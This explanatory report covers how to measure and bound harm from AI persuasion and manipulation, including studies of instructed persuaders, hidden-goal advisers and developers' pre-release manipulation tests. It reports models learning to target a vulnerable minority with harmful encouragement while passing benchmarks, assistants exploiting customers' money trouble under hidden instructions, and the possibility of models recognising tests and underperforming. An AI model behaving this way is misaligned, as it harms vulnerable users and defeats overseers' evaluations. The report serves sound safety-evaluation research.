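Some bad outcomes are so common that counting them reveals little about the chatbot. Suppose participants choose between two savings plans, one clearly better for them. The chatbot harms a person who would choose the better plan without it (Y(0) = 1) but the worse plan with it (Y(1) = 0). Nobody can observe both choices for the same person, so a trial can only give a range for the fraction harmed.

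Let p₀ be the share of the control group who choose well and p₁ the share of the chatbot group who do. Everyone whom the chatbot harms would have chosen well without it, so the fraction harmed cannot exceed p₀. They all choose badly with it, so the fraction cannot exceed 1 − p₁ either. And if fewer people choose well with the chatbot than without it, it must have harmed at least enough people to account for the difference. Together,

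max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a trial in which half of each group has the good outcome, so the average effect is zero. The treatment may have affected nobody, or it may have helped half the population and harmed the other half, so the fraction harmed can be anything from 0 to 50%. No number of additional participants would narrow this range.

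Covariates, meaning things that researchers know about participants before the trial, do narrow it. Researchers can calculate the range separately for each kind of person and then average. In this invented example, half the participants are experienced investors and half are novices:

| Participants | Choose well without the chatbot | Choose well with it | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 60% | 80% | 0–20% |
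| Novices | 40% | 20% | 20–40% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 50% | 50% | 0–50% |
| Everyone, using experience | 50% | 50% | 10–30% |

The average effect is still zero, but the chatbot has now certainly harmed at least a tenth of the participants. Kallus proves that no method can give a narrower range from the same information. We could find the exact fraction only if, within each kind of person, everyone in at least one arm had the same outcome, which rarely happens.

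The upper limit is more useful for severe harm. If only 0.1% of the chatbot group stop taking their medicine, the chatbot cannot have caused more than 0.1% to stop. The range is nearly useless on a political question that divides people evenly. Neither answer is the "good" one, so the range describes only how many people the chatbot pushed from one side to the other.

### Systems that single out susceptible people

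Harm may fall on a minority by chance, but a system may also treat susceptible people differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training could produce this behaviour in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They trained small models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to act on the urges.

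Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also mixed safety data into the training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it made models look better on the tests. The experiments used another AI model in place of real users to give feedback.

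More recent evidence comes from much newer models, but it concerns instructions, not training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the role of a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when given the instruction, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

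To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues paired each message from a vulnerable customer with one from a customer who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. In the nine open models, the instruction raised the rate at which replies exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. For the newest of Google's Gemini models in the study, both differences were about 20 points. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed the instruction, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money.

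Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did, so neither study shows how much harm targeting does to real people. But they show that an assurance based on the average user can be badly misleading, because the system may behave differently with the users who matter most.

### Why small groups need such large trials

If a share s of users are susceptible, a trial that recruits users at random needs 1/s times as many people to measure the effect on that group as precisely as the average effect on all users, or 50 times as many for a group of 2%. Showing that the group's effect differs from everyone else's takes 1/(s(1 − s)) times as many people, because both effects are uncertain. Even when the two groups are equal in size, this is four times as many, and it rises to 16 times if the difference that matters is half as large as the average effect.

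The table applies these factors to a baseline of 430 people per arm. A trial needs that many to bound an average effect at 0.2 standard deviations, assuming as before that the true effect is zero and that the trial should pass 90% of the time.

| Group's share of users | People per arm to bound the effect in the group | People per arm to bound its difference from other users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 860 | 1,720 |
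| 10% | 4,300 | 4,780 |
| 2% | 21,500 | 21,900 |

Few trials come close to the figures in the last row. Jiang and colleagues report that Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants. A 2% minority would be about 200 people, spread over three topics and three countries.

If researchers know who is susceptible, they can recruit only those people, and 430 participants per arm is enough again. However, many trials exclude the most vulnerable people on ethical grounds. If researchers do not know who is susceptible, they have to test many possible groups and correct for the number they test.

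### Getting more from each participant and from real use

Asking for opinions before the conversation helps with subgroups as much as with averages. The same 45% reduction would bring the 21,500 people per arm in the table down to about 11,800. Covariates are less useful for finding susceptible people if susceptibility changes with the situation. Someone who is calm when filling in the first questionnaire may be in distress a month later. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that participants complied more or less readily depending on whether a message invoked authority, urgency or other people's behaviour, and concludes that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait.

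Repeated measurement can reveal a susceptible minority even when nobody knows in advance who belongs to it. Suppose that 10,000 people each consider 40 topics and discuss a random 20 of them with the chatbot. If a person's answers vary from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of that person's average effect is 25 × √(2/20) ≈ 7.9 points. If the chatbot is harmless and the errors are normally distributed, about 57 people would appear to have moved by more than 20 points by chance. If the chatbot moves 2% of people by 20 points, the expected number rises to about 156. Researchers could not tell which of the 156 were susceptible, but they would know that some were, even though the average effect is only 0.4 points. This design assumes that discussing one topic does not affect answers about another, and it cannot measure an event that happens to a person only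 once.

Much of the evidence about rare and severe harm has to come from use after release. Doctors report suspected side effects of drugs already on sale, and a chatbot developer can likewise collect reports of suicides, fraud or abandoned medical treatment. Such reports can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for. They cannot establish its rate, because many cases go unreported, particularly if the victims do not realise that the chatbot misled them. They also do not show whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

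A developer can test whether a new version causes more severe events than the old one by releasing it to a random part of its users first and comparing the number of events. With about 1.9 million users in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases in 100,000. A popular chatbot has enough users for this, but a recruited panel would be too small. The developer would have to learn of the events equally well in both groups, and the comparison would not detect a harm that both versions cause equally often. The participants would also be the users whom the assurance was supposed to protect.

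## Single-conversation experiments with AI told to persuade

Most large experiments on AI influence test an instructed persuader, an AI system that researchers tell to move people towards a set position. Participants usually talk with it once, for 5 to 15 minutes. These experiments are much better at showing that a system can move people than at showing that it does not.

### How the experiments work

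Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults, using 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Their procedure is typical:

1. Each participant receives a political issue at random, rates their agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100, and explains their view in writing.
2. The researchers randomly assign the participant to an instructed persuader or to a control group. The AI's instructions state which position to argue for and usually suggest a strategy, such as giving facts and evidence.
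3. The participant and the AI exchange messages for at least two turns and at most ten. The average conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes.
4. The participant rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, using the initial ratings to make the estimate more precise.

On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The effect was 10.6 points with instructions that emphasised facts and evidence, and 8.3 points with instructions only to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o moved people about 3 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

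In this study, the control group had no persuasive conversation. In other studies, the control group chats with an AI about a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of chatting itself. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some control participants watched an unrelated video. Two well-known studies have no neutral group and instead compare AI systems that argue for opposite sides.

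### Arguing for opposite sides

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for one of the two main candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

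Americans whose AI argued for Harris were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those whose AI argued for Trump. For the Canadian and Polish candidates, the equivalent differences were between 6 and 10 points. These differences can combine the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so they may overstate the effect of one AI compared with no conversation. Intentions to vote for Harris rose by only 2.1 points between the start and end of the pro-Harris conversations.

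The study also shows that an average can hide an effect when many people start at the top of the scale. Many Harris supporters already rated their likelihood of voting at 100%. Talking to the pro-Harris AI instead of the pro-Trump AI raised that likelihood by 5.2 points among supporters who started below 100%, but by only 0.5 points among those who started at 100%. A developer could make a persuasive chatbot look harmless by choosing a question on which most people are already at the end of the scale.

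Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory and kept only people whose belief in it was between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. Their first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Random assignment directly supports only the difference between the groups, 25.7 points. Attributing each group's change to the AI requires assuming that beliefs would have stayed the same without a conversation. Costello and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier experiments in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

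The ordinary GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 11.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points. That average includes the 14.8% of conversations in which the AI did not try to promote the theory and belief fell by 14.4 points, so belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. The AI could also mislead people with true statements. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points.

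### AI against debaters and canvassers

Comparing AI with human persuaders in the same setting is one way to judge the size of these effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised version of their study of champion debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with an AI or a human without telling them which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did.

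| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

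Earlier comparisons with humans gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, but chance could explain only about a quarter of the variation between the estimates. The studies ranged from short messages written by GPT-3 to conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their average does not describe any particular system. In one of them, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. The near-zero average means that AI was about as persuasive as humans, not that it had no effect, so a developer should not cite it as reassurance.

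### Opinions and actions

People's opinions and actions can change separately. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to get participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

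In the experiment with the larger effect on signing, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by at least 0.39. The second figure is a minimum because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 50 percentage points. An AI with these effects would meet a limit of 0.2 standard deviations on changes in opinion while persuading about 20 more people in every hundred to sign.

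Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found no sign that the conditions that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across 8 persuasion strategies. With so few conditions, this is weak evidence that the effects are unrelated. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

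The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the AI could mix all the strategies. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did.

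Costello and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction when they asked participants to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory, but none of them significantly increased the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it. Because an experiment on opinions cannot show how much a system affects actions, a developer who wants to make a claim about actions has to measure them.

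### Advisers with a hidden goal

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 30% of the AI's checkable claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to use made-up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to manipulation. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some participants had an AI instructed to help them, while others had one secretly instructed to steer them towards a particular harmful option. For a third group, the AI with the secret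 instructions also had a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the AI that secretly steered them and 28.3% with the helpful one. (These figures are from the paper's results section and match its reported effect size, but the abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Most participants still described the steering AI as helpful.

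Adding the psychological tactics made no detectable difference, and the rate in the financial decisions with them was 59.6%. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to sway people. But each group had only about 39 people, who made three decisions each, so the comparison has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points in either direction, and the tactics could still have a substantial effect.

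The 28.3% rate with the helpful AI is also hard to interpret because every participant talked to an AI, so nobody knows how many would have switched to a harmful option without one. The experiment measures the effect of the hidden goal, but it cannot show whether the helpful AI was safe.

### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

Someone who has just spent ten minutes with an AI arguing for higher taxes can easily guess the study's purpose and may change their answer to please the researchers. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Random assignment does not remove it, because the control group gets no such hint. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

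Costello and colleagues cite earlier research finding that demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments. They also argue that participants who wanted to please the researchers should have become more willing to post about the conspiracy theory as well as more inclined to believe it. This is suggestive but not decisive, because a person may be happy to move a slider for a researcher but reluctant to say they would promote a conspiracy theory in public.

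Lasting effects are also hard to explain as politeness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues still detected an effect on opinions five to ten months later, although only 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained. The follow-up cannot show how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that faded.

Real petitions and donations provide better evidence, because participants give up their contact details or money. Comparing an AI with a canvasser is better still. Participants can guess what either one wants equally well, so demand effects cannot easily explain why the AI raised three times as much for charity as the canvasser.

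If demand effects exaggerate a chatbot's influence, the upper confidence bound on that influence will be too high, which is unfair to the developer but does not falsely reassure the public. The assurance is at greater risk if participants hide a change of mind, perhaps to look independent or consistent with their first answer. A developer could test for this by telling a random half of participants that the researchers expect the chatbot to change their minds, and the other half that the researchers expect it not to. If the two halves give similar answers, demand effects are probably small.

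### Why the results are lower bounds on ability

Let s stand for everything about how someone sets up a model, including its instructions, the length of its messages and any extra training. Let τ(s) be the average effect on a given outcome and population with that set-up. The model's ability to persuade is the largest effect that any set-up can produce:

ability = max τ(s), over all possible s.

An experiment estimates τ(s) only for the set-ups it tests. Ability is the maximum of τ(s), so it cannot be smaller than any of these effects. If D is the estimated effect and SE its standard error, D − 1.645 × SE is therefore a 95% lower bound on ability. The upper confidence bound limits only the effect of the tested set-up, because a different prompt might have a much larger effect.

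Persuasiveness varies widely between set-ups. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an overall average of 9.4. They selected those combinations using predictions from separate data, so lucky results did not inflate the estimate. Telling the AI to appeal to a person's moral values, or to listen at length before making an argument, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

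In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, limiting the AI to human speed and message length reduced its effect by 4.2 points. A developer who tested only the limited version would underestimate the model's ability to persuade. A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the election experiments made the related objection that political operatives might push an AI's limits further than the researchers' carefully written instructions did.

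A model may also have a small effect because it refuses to follow its instructions. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations, and average belief in the theories fell by 14 points. The drop shows that the model could change people's minds. Its refusals are reassuring about how it behaves under those instructions, but they do not show what it could do if someone got around them. Researchers should therefore report how often a model tried to persuade people, as well as the average effect.

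These experiments all test an AI told to persuade, so none of them measures what an ordinary assistant does to its users without that instruction. In a single conversation on the same topic, an instructed persuader plausibly moves people at least as much as an ordinary assistant would, but the experiments do not establish this. Its effect may not be an upper bound for everyday use, because it may refuse to persuade, and an ordinary assistant may influence people through many conversations or on topics that nobody tested. Even if it were an upper bound, it would often be 10 points or more, which is far too high if an effect of 2 points matters. To make a useful claim about everyday use, a developer has to test the assistant with its everyday instructions.

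## Manipulation tests that developers run before release

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published the fullest account of how a developer tests its models for manipulation. In its experiments on people, the company instructs the model to persuade them, because it wants to know what someone trying to manipulate others could do with the model. It then considers the results when deciding whether to release the model.

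### Capability levels and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind organises this testing around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In September 2025, it introduced a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a baseline without generative AI.

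Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates process harms, in which a model circumvents someone's reasoning, from outcome harms, such as lost money or damage to democracy. Only outcome harms count towards the level, so failed attempts at manipulation do not count.

Each level has an alert threshold slightly below it, meant to warn the company that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls this a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the level. That assumption is reasonable only if the tests can measure how close a model is to the level, and if models do not improve by more than the buffer between tests.

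Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules, appeared in April. It still labels the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that the level may change substantially. For manipulation, the main change was a recommendation for stronger protection against theft of the model. The new version also introduced a lower tier of levels for harm that is significant but not severe. That tier covers weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation, so manipulation that does moderate harm has no formal level. (Google says that its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.)

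Under these rules, a model below every level poses an acceptable risk and may go on sale. A model that reaches the manipulation level needs safeguards and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If a model only reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan may be to move the threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the manipulation level.

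### The Gemini 3 Pro test

For the November 2025 release of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a set position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

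On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did. The two models did not differ significantly. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had "no significant uplift versus prior models" and had not reached the manipulation level.

How much reassurance this gives depends on the sample size, which is unclear. The company reports 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the flashcard condition "for each model". Those numbers add up to 610, so either the 421 people were split between the two models or the total was larger than 610. The table shows the precision under each reading for an outcome that about half of participants show. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound if the estimated difference were exactly zero.

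| Comparison | People per group | 95% margin of error (percentage points) | Upper bound if the estimate is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against flashcards | 421 and 189 | ±8.6 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro, sharing the 421 | about 210 each | ±9.6 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro, 421 each | 421 each | ±6.8 | 5.7 |

If the 421 people were split between the models, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to persuade about 14 more people in every hundred than its predecessor for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each model had 421 people, the figure is about 10. The test would almost certainly have detected a 20-point increase, so it is decent evidence against a large increase in ability. But it did not rule out a smaller, still sizeable improvement, and finding "no significant uplift" is not the same as passing an equivalence test.

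The company also says the results "did not near alert thresholds", but it does not publish the threshold for manipulation. Outsiders therefore can't check how close the results came to the threshold, or whether it is sensible.

A separate automated test counted manipulative tactics in the models' replies. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help a user decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the newer model more effective, though an experiment of this size could easily have missed a moderate increase. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies, but this test did not measure how the replies affected readers.

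### Nine experiments with the same model

The study that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026 gives a much more detailed picture of Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine experiments cover three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the 10,101 participants to each of three conditions:

- **Cards.** Participants read information cards and did not talk to an AI.
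- **AI with a goal.** The model had a hidden goal of moving the participant one way, but its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **AI told to manipulate.** The model had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed proposals such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, and could ask to meet an adviser or stake a real bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one of which was more effective but more likely to cause side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser or spend some of their bonus on a trial pack. The campaign groups,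 funds and supplements were all fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of belief change. People who started on the side that the AI or cards favoured, or exactly in the middle, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. People who started on the opposite side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

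| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
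| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effects varied so much by domain that a test in one would have been a poor guide to the others. The AI had by far its largest effects in finance, where the odds of a strengthened belief were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards. In policy, they were 1.5 times as high. In health, the AI that merely had a goal was significantly worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, with an odds ratio of 0.73, and neither AI condition significantly changed either health action.

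Each odds ratio compares the AI with cards that were also one-sided, rather than with no influence at all. The cards strengthened beliefs in 17% of the relevant participants in finance but 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more convincing because they were written as focus-group reviews. The AI may therefore look weaker in health partly because the cards there were more persuasive. A developer could lower every odds ratio by writing more persuasive cards.

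This design is defensible because the capability level concerns what a manipulator gains from the model over existing methods, such as one-sided leaflets. An assurance that the model does not manipulate its users, however, would also need a group that reads balanced material or nothing.

### Do the manipulative tactics work?

Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the AI used eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. In the policy experiments, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate, against 8.8% from the AI given only a goal. Yet the two AI conditions differed significantly in only three of the twelve outcomes above, with the AI told to manipulate having the larger effect each time: strengthened beliefs in the finance experiments, and both belief measures in the health experiments.

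The extra tactics may still have had an effect in the other nine, where the difference was not significant. For petition signing, the estimated difference between the two AI conditions is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to 5.5, so the extra tactics could have produced five more signatures per hundred people.

People whose AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move in its direction, while attacking an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with larger shifts. But individual tactics were not assigned at random. A model may use guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

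The counts are unreliable because another AI model did the counting. It matched human labels about 95% of the time on clear cases, but only 57% of the time on a set of hard ones. On a small sample of those hard cases, experts agreed with the AI only slightly more than expected by chance, and they agreed with ordinary people even less. A developer who reports the percentage of replies that contain manipulative tactics should also publish figures like these.

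The model had a hidden goal in both AI conditions, so neither resembles an ordinary assistant. The closest version in the study, whose only task was to help users decide, used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies to simulated users. No human participant talked to that version, so its effect on people is unknown.

### Later models and other developers

Google DeepMind repeated the evaluation for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. The largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6 compared with the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and the model stayed below the alert threshold. If half of the people in the baseline group changed their belief, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 78% changed theirs with the AI. If the threshold is an odds ratio on this measure, it must be higher than 3.6. The model card includes no margin of error, and two models with the same maximum can differ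 on every other measure.

Other developers have published less thorough tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) relies on MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised for two AI models. One model has to get the other to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without saying the word itself or letting the other guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model, compared with 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded from this that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

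The game involves no people, so it cannot set a limit on how much a model might change people's beliefs. A low score is also weak evidence that the model is bad at manipulation, since leading someone towards a particular word has little in common with arguing about their savings. xAI runs other tests that are relevant to a model's propensity to manipulate. In one, where the model is pressured to lie, Grok 4.20 contradicted its own beliefs on 27% of questions, down from 43% for Grok 4.

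Anthropic published research on the persuasiveness of its models in 2024. Akbulut and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among several companies whose public documents refer to manipulation or related ideas. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework. Companies that want to test on people can now use Google DeepMind's method instead of inventing their own, because it has released all the materials needed to run its studies, according to King (2026) in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*. A shared method would make results from different companies much easier to compare.

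### What the European code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a company following the Code might promise. METR based the example mainly on the Code but added some material of its own, and it does not guarantee that the example complies fully.

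In METR's example, a developer always assesses harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Manipulation here means strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised messages. The developer makes a full assessment before putting the model on the market and whenever the model or its uses change materially. It also reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed. The tests have to meet scientific standards in three respects:

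- **Internal validity**, meaning that the result is correct for the conditions tested. A comparison of two models should therefore have enough participants to detect a difference that matters.
- **External validity**, meaning that the result holds outside the test. King cautions that behaviour in Google DeepMind's laboratory setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.
- **Reproducibility**, meaning that others can repeat the test and get the same result.

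The example also requires strong elicitation, which means a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability. Independent evaluators get access to versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Testing such a version could have changed Google DeepMind's health results. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made the model repetitive and less engaging, so the experiment may have measured the safeguards more than the model's ability to manipulate. Their studies also leave out highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, and they tested paid online participants rather than people making high-stakes decisions.

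### Should the results decide a release?

The best argument for a binding rule is that companies can easily ignore a test that has no consequences. A company that has spent heavily on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result, and a threshold set in advance makes that harder. The tests are also deliberately tough in one respect, because the model is instructed to manipulate, and most users will never encounter a model with such instructions. Little could replace these tests, since only experiments on people measure what a model does to people.

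However, such a rule could block a model that persuades by explaining things well. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the effects in finance may have been large partly because people engaged more deeply with the technical details in conversation than they did with cards. That would be a bad reason to hold back a model. A large effect is a reason to read the transcripts and investigate before release, but it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to release the model.

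The opposite worry, that the rule is too permissive, is more serious for assurance. Google DeepMind sets its own unpublished threshold and may change it. The company could still release a model that reaches the manipulation level if rival models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because it would then consider the added risk small. That reasoning makes sense for a single company, but if every company follows it, the standard can fall to that of the least careful one.

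If the only test were whether a new model is significantly more manipulative than the last, developers would have an incentive to run small experiments, which are less likely to detect a difference. Each model in a series could also be a little more persuasive than the one before without any single comparison being significant.

A model might also recognise the test and hold back. In its safety audits, xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned being evaluated about 9% of the time, and it notes that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks. Manipulation experiments need the same scrutiny because a model that holds back will pass them.

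A large effect should delay a release until someone has worked out what caused it. A small effect should count in the model's favour only if its upper confidence bound falls below a published threshold. Suppose the threshold is that a new model may win over at most 5 more people in every hundred than its predecessor. If the two models are equally persuasive, a trial needs about 1,700 people per model to have a 90% chance of showing that the new model meets the threshold, or twice as many for a belief measure that applies to only half the participants. That is several times the size of the Gemini 3 Pro test, but a company that has already run experiments on 10,000 people could easily run one.

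## What research ethics allows to be tested on people

A larger trial gives a tighter bound, but only on the kinds of influence that researchers are allowed to expose people to. Research ethics normally requires researchers to tell participants what will happen and get their consent. That makes it hard to study covert influence, where the person doesn't know they are being influenced or doesn't know the aim. If participants are told that a chatbot will secretly steer them towards a savings plan, the influence is no longer covert, and the warning may change how they respond.

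### Consent and its exceptions

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Its principle of respect for persons requires that people get adequate information and decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid injuring participants, and to keep risks low and benefits high. Justice requires researchers to choose participants fairly, so they should not recruit poor or sick people merely because they are available or easy to manipulate.

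The commission accepted that full disclosure sometimes ruins a study. Researchers may withhold information if the study truly depends on doing so, if any undisclosed risk is no more than minimal, and if they have an adequate plan for debriefing (explaining afterwards what they concealed). They may never hide a risk in order to recruit people, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. If a participant asks a chatbot with a hidden goal whether someone told it what to recommend, an honest answer would reveal what the study is hiding, and a lie would arguably break this last rule.

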